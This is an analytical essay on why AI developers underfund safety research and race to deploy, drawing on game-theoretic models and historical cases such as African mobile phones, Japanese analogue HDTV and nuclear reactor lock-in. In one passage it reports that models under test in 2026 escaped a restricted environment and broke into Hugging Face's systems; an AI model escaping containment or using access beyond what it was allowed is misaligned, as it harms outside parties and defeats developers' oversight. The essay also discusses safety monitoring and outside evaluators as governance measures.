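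Philanthropy is small by comparison. EA Crux Project, a machine-compiled wiki, puts the AI safety giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna at about $336 million and that of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, at more than $150 million. These figures should be treated with caution, because the wiki describes the $336 million as 12 per cent of the couple's giving, but it is only about 8 per cent of the $4 billion it credits them with. It seems clear that donors could not pay for safety research on the scale of a frontier laboratory's computing budget, though they can pay for evaluators, training and small research groups.

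Governments have also funded some shared work. Britain spent £100 million to start its AI taskforce, and in July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The laboratories in the formula cannot share costs in this way.

Staff figures are harder to find, but publications are a rough substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. It found that the share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams now publish more. Counting titles also gives a two-page note the same weight as a year's work by twenty people, so it is a poor measure of how many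 people work on safety.

Whether 6 per cent is too little depends on what more money would buy. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan models a laboratory that initially devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research. Raising this to almost 15 per cent by cutting service to customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Concentrating the extra safety work early, with the same loss of service, lowers the chance to 51 per cent. These results come from the same invented scenario as Gan's work on pauses, so they give reason to suspect underfunding but do not measure it.

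### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent?

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, and created a Superalignment team to do the work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled for computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Fortune relied on anonymous sources, but Leike's public complaint makes the account more credible.

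OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total computing power has since grown 2.5-fold a year, the promised amount would have been 1.3 per cent of it by July 2026. A pledge like this matters less each year unless the company renews it. Since nobody outside OpenAI could check how it used its chips, breaking the promise did the company little harm beyond damaging its reputation and driving away some staff.

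### Is expected progress the reason?

Companies expect AI to make safety research easier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher and gives help with alignment as one reason for building it. Someone who believes that target will be met has a reason to leave some safety work until then, though this doesn't show that OpenAI is doing so.

Expected progress also doesn't easily explain why safety gets a small share of research spending, since better tools will make capability research cheaper too, and companies still spend heavily on that now. Developing a better model early brings a company customers, while an early safety result mostly helps other people. This suggests that safety's share is small because of competition and free riding, and that expected progress mainly affects which safety projects companies postpone.

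Competition is one possible reason, and there is some direct evidence for it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Anthropic's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others went ahead without them. A company could accept this argument against pausing alone and still spend more on safety. But moving computing power to safety research also slows capability research, so the same worry applies in a milder form.

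A shortage of researchers probably did more to limit safety spending a few years ago, because a safety team can't use extra chips without people to design experiments. AI agents can now do some alignment research for $22 an hour, so the shortage is a weaker excuse for spending little, at least on problems with measurable answers.

Managers may also doubt that the danger is serious. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) cite a Future of Life Institute assessment in which no company scored above a D for planning against existential risks, even though companies expected to build human-level AI within the decade. They list competition, corporate indifference and failures of coordination among the factors that worsen AI risks, and any of the three could help explain the low scores.

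The explanations predict different things, so better data could separate them.

| Explanation | Data needed | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected progress | Safety spending by type of work | Companies postpone work that AI will soon make cheap but fund slow work now |
| Free riding | Spending on published and private safety work | Companies cut shared work when others start to fund it |
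| Competition | Safety's share over time and the developer's lead | The share falls when rivals catch up and rises when everyone slows down |
| Scarce talent | Vacancies, pay and idle computing power | Safety teams have money and chips they cannot use |
| Doubt about the risk | Managers' private estimates of the danger | Spending follows those estimates and rises after incidents |

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a sample disclosure that also counts idle chips and safeguards on customers' use. Testing for free riding would require companies to separate the safety work they share from the work they keep to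 themselves.

Auditors would also need definitions that companies cannot easily exploit. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count doubtful work as capability research, because companies will have a reason to relabel it as safety. This makes sense for enforcing a limit, but in research into why companies spend so little on safety, it would understate that spending. The auditors should therefore report doubtful work separately.

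A coordinated slowdown among AI developers may provide a natural experiment. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if one happens, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. If safety's share of resources then rose at several companies without a rule requiring it, that would suggest competition was a large part of why they had waited for others to pay for safety.

### When companies pay willingly

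Companies often fund safety when they benefit from it themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI does not plan to pass this on to customers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began hosting outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

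OpenAI had strong private reasons to act in August. In July, models it was testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. An incident like that can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. OpenAI also could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The 20 per cent therefore shows how much a developer will commit once a danger threatens its own business. It doesn't make up for the broken pledge, because it goes to protecting OpenAI's own systems instead of to research that everyone can use.

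The law can give a company its own reason to pay for safety when the market does not. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* explains that one of the company's safety frameworks also serves to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Fear of losing staff can also give a company a reason to pay. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so a company that underfunds its safety team may lose researchers it trained to a rival.

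Such benefits shorten the delay in the five-laboratory example. If the laboratory that pays also gains $6 million in new sales, without taking any from the others, it waits 2.2 years longer than would be best for the group, instead of 3.2. Companies can also give up some immediate income. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up.

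Companies' private motives to pay for safety are strongest for harms that customers notice and courts can put a price on. They are weaker for a catastrophe, since no company can pay more in damages than it owns. Companies acting on these motives also tend to spend after an incident, which is too late for safeguards that take a long time to develop. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models, have auditors check their controls and give a board committee oversight. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

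Paying for independent testing is difficult even for a willing company, because readers have less reason to trust an evaluator whose income comes from the company it is judging. METR refuses payment for its evaluations, so its dependence on donors does not prove that laboratories are unwilling to pay. A laboratory that wants credible tests can offer access and computing power, but someone else has to pay the evaluators' salaries.

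## Why might developers refuse to wait when all would gain from it?

Developers can build and release models too quickly because a rival that releases first may take customers who never come back. Economists call acting early to keep a rival from acting first "preemption". It can make every developer hurry even when each would earn more, and run less risk, if they all waited. Free riding also makes the same developers slow to pay for safety.

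### How a rival uses up the value of waiting

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026) models two developers whose products get better and safer the longer they work on them. Suppose that quality after t years is 1 − exp(−t), where 1 is a perfect model, that customers pay in proportion to quality, and that the discount rate is 10 per cent. A developer with no rival would release after 2.4 years, at 91 per cent of perfect quality.

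Competition can make developers release early if whoever releases first keeps 70 per cent of the market for good. If two developers both waited 2.4 years, each would get half the market, worth 0.36, where 1 is the value of having a perfect model and the whole market today. But either could release a day early and get 0.50 instead. The other would expect this and plan to release a day before that, so the planned date keeps getting earlier. This stops only when going first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and later selling a finished model to the remaining 30 per cent. The first release then comes in less than five months, at 32 per cent of perfect quality. Each developer ends up with 0.21, or 40 per cent less than if both had waited.

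Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that, with two firms, the threat of preemption makes going first worth exactly as much as going second, so the race eliminates the advantage the leader hoped to gain. This equality need not hold with three or more firms.

They also found an exception. If a firm gains little enough by preempting its rival, both can wait until the date that is best for them jointly. Suppose waiting is worth 10 to each firm. A firm that jumps ahead earns 3 a month until its rival follows, and 6 in total after that. If the rival follows within a month, jumping ahead is worth 9 and both firms wait. If the rival takes two months, jumping ahead is worth 12, and neither firm can count on the other to wait. Whether they wait therefore depends on how quickly each can see and respond to the other's move.

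Uncertainty can also restore waiting. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, working paper 2000, journal version 2002) models two firms that can each pay to start research towards the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Discovery comes at random, so the firm that starts second may still win. But if discovery comes almost as soon as research starts, the first firm starts once the patent is worth the cost of the research. In the earlier example with 40 per cent volatility, a firm with no rival would have waited until the patent was worth 2.9 times that cost, so preemption removes all of that margin.

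When discovery is slower, a head start is worth less. Starting first also prompts the rival to start sooner than it otherwise would, because it may lose the patent if it keeps waiting. Each firm may therefore hold back to avoid setting off a race. Suppose that the discount rate is 10 per cent, the patent's value has no trend and each project succeeds at a rate of 10 per cent a year. By Weeds's formulas, joint delay cannot last if the volatility of the patent's value is 40 per cent, but it can if volatility is 100 per cent. In that case, the firms wait even longer than a single firm would.

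The value of frontier AI is uncertain, but Weeds's firms can lose only what they spend on research. A developer of dangerous AI can also cause a catastrophe, which seems likely to make it more cautious.

### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two players are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays I. With probability p the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

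Lead: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follow: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines. When a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first, it disappears, and leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)p).

In an example where the investment is 1, the AI has an even chance of being safe, each player loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the second mover wins nothing, a player will race once the prize exceeds 2. But deployment breaks even only at a prize of 22, when half the prize covers the investment of 1 and the expected loss of 10. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the suicide region. With a prize of 12, the leader expects to lose 5 and the follower 10, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

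Making the catastrophe worse does not change the point at which players start to race. If D doubles to 40, deployment breaks even at 42, but players still race from 2. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

Greater danger can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at 50 per cent and its rival's at 45, and an unsafe deployment would mean a loss of 20. It then believes that going first reduces its expected loss by 5 per cent of 20, or 1. That equals the cost of the investment, so it would race however small the prize. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. Both developers can have it at once, even though at most one of them can be the safer.

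The result depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan's follower faces the full risk because the other player deploys in its place, just as early and with the same chance of safety. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting then carries only q times the expected loss, and the prize needed to justify going first becomes

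V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) / p,

which in the example is 22 − 20q. A developer certain that its rival will deploy races from 2. One that gives its rival an even chance of holding back races from 12, and one certain that its restraint will be matched waits until 22. In the last two cases a larger D does make it more cautious. Tan finds the same for nuclear weapons, since a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

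Tan's formulas also compare choices at a single moment. They do not calculate how much a player would gain from another year of safety research, although Tan assumes that such research raises p. The model explains why waiting does not protect a player who expects to be preempted, but it does not show that this expectation is correct.

### Making the leader pay

Tan's main remedy is a liability that falls only on the player that deploys. Because it lowers the leader's payoff but not the follower's, it does not cancel when the two are compared. A leader that loses an extra X when its AI is unsafe goes first only when the prize exceeds (I + (1 − p)X)/p, again assuming that the follower gets nothing.

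To choose X, Tan adds up the two players' payoffs. A catastrophe reduces their combined payoff by 40, so deployment benefits them as a pair only if the prize exceeds 42. Setting X at 40, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, raises the leader's threshold to 42.

A court could not collect the money after human extinction, so Tan wants the developer to deposit it before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This rule differs slightly from the formula, in which the developer pays X only when the AI is unsafe. If the developer were certain to forfeit the deposit, 20 would be enough in the example.

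Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a partial liability still helps. With X at 10, the race starts at 12 instead of 2. The rule is more practical for severe disasters that people survive, such as a power grid failure, because their cost is finite and a regulator can estimate it. Even there, Tan's sum counts only the two players' losses, and including the public's would make it far larger. A developer that expects total dominance from winning might also decide that the prize is worth the deposit. Tan would therefore combine liability with sharing the prize, since nobody would gain by going first if the follower received half.

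### When danger does restrain a race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. The firms face a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safety level, and that risk can grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

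A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers it at the smaller rate β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both slow to the speed of safety, a fraction g of full speed.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. At a discount rate of r, pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

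years of current profit, because the firms stay at the safety level and face no hazard. When they race, the gap widens and the hazard may rise over time. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, h, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Racing is then worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + h).

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger, which means

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

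The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down, so the firms prefer pacing if the hazard they avoid is at least as large. If the hazard is smaller, an agreement to pace forever cannot last, because either firm could do better by racing, whatever the other did.

A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether mutual racing can last. Consider a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than before because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. But until the rival catches up, the leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the safety level, so it can avoid the hazard by slowing down. If the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down even if the rival will never cooperate.

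Suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, the discount rate is 30 per cent and g is one half. The cutoffs are then 10 and 20 per cent a year. The table assumes a constant hazard whenever capability is above the safety level. Its last column shows the longest time firms would pause together for safety to catch up if they start level with each other but ahead of safety.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing, in years of current profit | Value of pacing | Which of the two can last? | Longest pause |
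|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing | None |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Either | About 1 year |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.0 | Pacing | About 2 years |

In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing, but each wants to pace only if the other does. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing. But if each expects the other to race, both race, and neither can fix this by slowing down alone.

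According to the last column, if safety is more than about a year behind in the middle row, or two years in the bottom row, the firms lose more by waiting than they gain, so they keep racing. A pacing agreement could therefore fail because it came too late, even though the danger would be greater by then.

Firms in this model also count only their own lost profits. In the top row they race at a hazard of 5 per cent a year, which gives a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, a risk few members of the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to cooperate if they took society's losses into account.

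### What rivals cannot see

Threats can keep firms to a slower pace only if each firm notices when a rival speeds up. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in secret and build a lead before anyone responded. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the advance.

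With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 15 per cent, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about three years. At 11 per cent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is six months. The lag makes no difference above the higher cutoff, where firms can always sustain pacing, or below the lower one, where they never can. Secrecy therefore matters most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by revealing internal progress early, for example by having evaluators like METR work inside the company.

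Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives reasons for more pessimism. It assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart, and that the hazard comes only from advancing the technology, not from using what exists. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both always stop eventually. But if they find out slowly enough, both may keep advancing forever, which makes eventual disaster certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival, unaware, kept advancing and endangering them both.

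Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If each considers this likely enough, both race until disaster, even if neither is a fanatic. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Faster detection can then make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, so each would prefer to stop second.

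### Why the two answers differ

A firm level with a rival that never slows down is in the same position as Tan's follower. The frontier moves at the same speed whatever the firm does, so slowing down would reduce its profit without improving safety. This holds in both Tan's model and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Unlike Tan, Fudenberg and Koh allow restraint to reduce the danger in two ways. A leader can slow the frontier by itself for a time, and a rival can respond to a firm's restraint by slowing down too.

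In Tan's model, either player can deploy immediately, a single deployment ends the game, and the loser may get nothing. A firm that holds back therefore risks much more than it would in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where no single step decides the race and a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up.

Tan discusses a third model, published by the RAND Corporation in 2025, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan explains this result by saying that RAND's players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it. This describes the models fairly but assumes that a race under way cannot slow down, which is the point in dispute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. The size of the lead is particularly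 important in its model, because a state that is ahead may pause while it still has the advantage, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners.

Greater danger restrains a race if a firm that slows down changes what others do, or if that firm is the one developing the most advanced AI. It does not if each firm thinks that the catastrophe will happen whether or not it slows down, and that only the winner will gain anything from the race.

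### Which model do developers resemble?

Developers have described preferences close to those in the middle row of the table. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In December, Amodei again gave only conditional support, saying he would back a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

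Their actions early in the year looked more like Tan's model. Qi recounts that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going, which is the cancellation Tan describes. Two months earlier, Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and OpenAI had moved staff and money from planned products to its response. When the lead changes this easily, a leader that slows down gains little safe time before a rival passes it.

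The incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test broke into real computer systems, were close to the kind of warning shot that Tan expects to have little effect. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race. A few days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* would lead us to expect something like this if developers had come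 to think the hazard was higher.

But a developer gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown. In both models a firm gains when its rival slows down, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has a reason to praise restraint even if it intends to race. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes divisions over a coordinated slowdown that appeared within days, and METR found in October that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The September statements had not yet produced the behaviour they recommended. This does not prove bad faith, because in the middle row a firm that sincerely prefers pacing will still race until it can rely on the others.

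OpenAI's training pause in August is better evidence, since the company gave something up. Any damage to business from the Hugging Face break-in would fall mainly on OpenAI rather than its rivals. This fits Tan's argument for liability, that a developer becomes careful when it bears a cost its competitors do not.

American developers in late 2026 seem to be in a position where either racing or pacing could last, and they seem to be racing. China makes it harder for them to switch to pacing. American laboratories can hire one another's staff and admit the same evaluators, but they know less about what Chinese laboratories have built and not released. This combines the long lag in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with the low trust in *Racing to Ruin*. If developers come to believe that one release will decide everything, Tan's model will fit them better, and the same facts about danger will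 do less to restrain them. Proposals for pacing have to deal with both possibilities.

### What racing does to safety work

Tan assumes that the chance of safe AI rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If two years of research would bring that chance to 50 per cent, Tan's formula gives only 29 per cent after one year. With the other numbers unchanged, cutting research from two years to one raises the prize at which deployment breaks even from 22 to about 52, but it raises the prize at which players start to race only from 2 to 3.4. Shortening safety research therefore makes deployment much less worthwhile but barely discourages players from deploying first.

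Developers may overlook this loss if they hope safety work will soon be cheaper. A developer that expects AI to finish the safety research just before deployment might put the chance of success at 90 per cent. Deployment then appears to break even at a prize of 3.3, so a prize of 5 looks like a gain of 1.5. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the developer is accepting an expected loss of 8.5. It does not realise that it is racing against its own interests, because its estimate includes safety work that nobody has done yet.

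In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*'s model, faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that keep level with safety give up less growth. But it does not guarantee pacing, so the hope for faster safety progress is not necessarily harmless. If the hazard grows in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, and slowly enough, firms can keep racing each other even when safety advances almost as fast as they can race.

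The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A developer who plans to have AI do the safety research believes that slowing capability would slow safety too, so racing looks like the quickest way to get the safety work done. But the gap between capability and safety closes only if safety advances faster than capability. If racing raised the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.8 while capability advanced at 1, the gap would still widen by 0.2 a year. If firms instead held capability to 0.5, safety would advance more slowly than under racing, but there would be no gap.

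Underfunding safety in turn makes racing more likely. With the numbers used in the table and a hazard of 12 per cent, firms can sustain pacing if safety advances at half of full speed. If free riding cuts that speed to a quarter, the lower cutoff rises from 10 to 15 per cent, which is above the hazard, and firms can no longer sustain pacing. To stay level with safety, each firm would have to hold back so much that it would rather take the risk.

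## What happened in earlier cases of skipping or delaying a technology?

AI is changing too quickly for anyone to know yet whether the firms and governments now waiting for better versions are right to wait, but older technologies have longer records. Many African countries never wired most homes for telephones and went straight to mobile phones. Japan spent more than a billion dollars on a television system that digital broadcasting overtook. The nuclear industry settled early on one kind of reactor, and people still argue about whether that was the right choice. American railways put off a safety system for decades. The encryption that protects the internet is still being replaced, and discoveries by AI have just brought some of the deadlines forward.

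### Telephones without wires

In the mid-1990s sub-Saharan Africa had about one fixed telephone line for every hundred people, and in many countries applicants waited years for the state monopoly to connect them. The monopolies knew that wiring the countryside would cost more than most households could repay. Few were deliberately waiting for mobile phones, which were then an expensive tool for business people.

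Once mobile phones became cheap, they spread fast. The Economist's *In much of sub-Saharan Africa, mobile phones are more common* reports that two-fifths of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile phone in 2016, although in most African countries less than half the population had electricity. According to TeleGeography's *Mobile as Infrastructure in Africa*, many African countries have more mobile subscriptions than people, but often fewer than ten fixed lines per hundred people. Subscriptions overstate ownership, because a person with two SIM cards counts twice.

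Skipping landlines saved African countries a lot of money. A telephone company has to run a separate wire to each home and cannot recover that money if the household stops paying, whereas one mobile mast serves everyone within several kilometres. A country that had wired its villages in 1990 would have owned a network its customers were about to abandon. African buyers also benefited because customers in richer countries had not waited, but had bought the first bulky handsets and paid for the early networks before cheap phones arrived.

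The delay left households and small businesses without telephones for decades, and they had no say in it. The success of mobile phones suggests that it was sensible not to lay copper wires in 2000, but not that anybody gained by having no telephone in 1980.

Mobile phones also reached some people much later than others. The World Economic Forum's *Can developing countries skip the landline?* (2015) reports that access among India's rural poor could be as low as 1 per cent, about the level among city dwellers in the early 1990s. Mobile phones also still depended on older technology. Phones and transmitter towers need power, which about 620 million Africans lacked, according to NEPAD's *Technological Leapfrogging*. Countries without copper wires also missed the cheapest early route to fast home internet. To make up for that, the Institute for Security Studies' *Leapfrogging* forecasts that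 Africa will rely on mobile and broadband subscriptions fed by high-speed cables. These cables are expensive to lay, and no country can skip them.

*Leapfrogging is overrated, says a Harvard development professor* (NextBillion, 2017) reports that Calestous Juma doubted that leapfrogging was the right way to think about these cases. He argued that mobile phones had not brought Africa the industrial growth people had hoped for, and that countries still had to build roads, power supplies and technical skills. This seems right, but it shows that people expected too much of the phones, not that skipping landlines was a mistake.

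### Japan's head start in television

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began working on high-definition television after the 1964 Tokyo Olympics. It chose an analogue system, which transmits the picture as a continuously varying signal, because digital systems were not yet well developed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Leader in TV Technology, Japan Now Lags in Digital Race*. The choice was reasonable, because an uncompressed digital high-definition picture takes about a billion bits a second and nobody had chips that could compress it. Even the analogue signal was too wide for a satellite channel. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *LSIs for analog high-definition television (MUSE system)* describes how engineers reduced its bandwidth from 20 megahertz to 8.1.

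NHK started experimental broadcasts in 1989 and regular trial broadcasts in 1991. In 1990, the American company General Instrument announced a digital system that could fit a high-definition picture into an ordinary television channel. Europe gave up its own analogue system in 1993. In February 1994, Japan's telecommunications ministry said that it too would go digital, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Japan stumbles in high-tech TV race*. NHK and its allies resisted. By June, NHK accepted that it would change over, but only in the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Shift to Digital HDTV, Japan Firm Says*. In 1998, when American stations began digital high-definition broadcasts, NHK was still broadcasting about 118 hours of analogue high-definition programmes a week.

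The Christian Science Monitor reported that by 1994 Japan had spent well over $1 billion on the technology, compared with about $200 million in the United States and $400 million in Europe. Electronics companies paid most of the Japanese total, and NHK's viewers paid part of it through their licence fees. People who bought early sets also lost out, because the sets could not receive later digital broadcasts without extra equipment.

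Hackaday's *Japan's Forgotten Analog HDTV Standard Was Well Ahead Of Its Time* (2025) reports that the system's pictures compare well in many ways with those of flat screens sold about 15 years later. Some of the money spent on the system kept its value, because cameras, studio equipment and the wide-screen format stayed useful under the digital standard. In the terms used for AI systems, these had high upgrade capture, while the analogue transmission method had almost none.

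American viewers waited about seven years longer than Japanese viewers for high-definition broadcasts, but they lost little by waiting because their ordinary colour televisions still worked. When American officials began looking for a standard in the late 1980s, the systems on offer were analogue or partly so. The United States held back largely because it did not want to depend on Japanese technology. Waiting had option value in McDonald and Siegel's sense, because it left the country free to use a digital breakthrough that nobody could have planned for.

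NHK's expensive mistake was probably expanding analogue broadcasting after 1990, when it could see digital coming, rather than choosing analogue in the 1960s. By 1990 most of the money was already spent and should not have influenced the decision, but abandoning the system would have meant admitting that rivals had overtaken it.

### Did the nuclear industry choose its reactor too soon?

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that people consider this design inferior to others, but that it dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. A design's lead can grow because builders learn from each reactor how to make the next one of the same kind better or cheaper.

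Suppose that doubling the number of reactors built to a design cuts their cost by 10 per cent. If the first reactor of design A costs 100, the eighth costs 73. If the first reactor of design B would cost 90, the next buyer chooses A. B would cost only 66 by its own eighth reactor, but nobody wants to pay for the first few, a situation economists call lock-in.

The Navy had good reasons not to wait. It was in an arms race and wanted submarines that could stay under water for weeks, and a light-water reactor is compact enough to fit inside one. Electricity companies were in less of a hurry and didn't need a compact reactor. They could have kept burning coal while engineers tried other designs, though coal smoke was killing people. But government-funded work for the Navy had given light water a head start, and companies built on it.

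*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that light water reactors blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. Others doubt that the rival designs lost because they never had a fair chance. Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. According to the historians Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France then spent 15 years trying to make a gas-cooled design with a graphite core the world's standard. France sold the last such plant to Spain in 1967.

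This failure could mean that the gas-cooled design was worse, or that light water's lead was already too big to overcome. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the costs of both designs after builders had equal experience with each. Canada's heavy-water reactors survived, which shows that a country could still choose a different design, but few did. Safety is also hard to compare, because nobody ran the alternatives at a similar scale and so there were fewer chances to discover their faults.

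According to Atomic Insights, American orders for nuclear plants had dried up five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a light-water plant in Pennsylvania. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) retells Cowan's history and says that the accident halted new nuclear power, but the earlier drop in orders means that fear of accidents cannot explain the whole decline. A safer reactor therefore might not have prevented it.

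Gans also questions the usual remedy for lock-in, which is to fund several designs at once. In his model two technologies compete, and either may turn out to be harmful. Suppose each advance adds 1 to a technology's benefit and the harm, if it occurs, subtracts 1.5. A harmful technology is then worth −0.5 after one advance, so society should drop it, but 0.5 after two, so society should keep it. Putting more research into the leading design can therefore protect society as much as developing a substitute. The substitute may have hidden faults too, and few people will have used it enough to find them. But improving the leading design works only if the harm is limited. If the harm subtracted 10, two advances would not be enough and society would need a substitute.

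### A train brake that took fifty years

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the crew is about to run a red signal or take a curve too fast. It tracks the train's position by satellite and receives instructions by radio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American rail accidents but cannot order railways to make changes. The NTSB first raised the idea of positive train control in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*.

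At that date railways had reason to wait for better technology. Satellite positioning gave only occasional fixes, too few to track a moving train, and the available automatic brakes relied on trackside equipment that was expensive to install over long distances. Some lines had this equipment, which partly substituted for the new system. By the late 1990s continuous satellite positioning was in general use, but railways were still not required to install the new system. Railways also share tracks, so the system is worth less to one railway if other companies' trains cannot use it, which gave each a reason to let the others install it first.

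Meanwhile, accidents continued. In 2003 a train run by Metra, Chicago's commuter railway, derailed at 68 miles per hour where the limit was 10, injuring 47 people. In 2005 two freight trains collided head-on in Mississippi, killing four crew members and starting a fire that burned for 15 hours. The NTSB called for train control after both accidents. TribLive reports that, according to the agency, the system could have prevented more than 150 crashes that have killed about 300 people since 1969.

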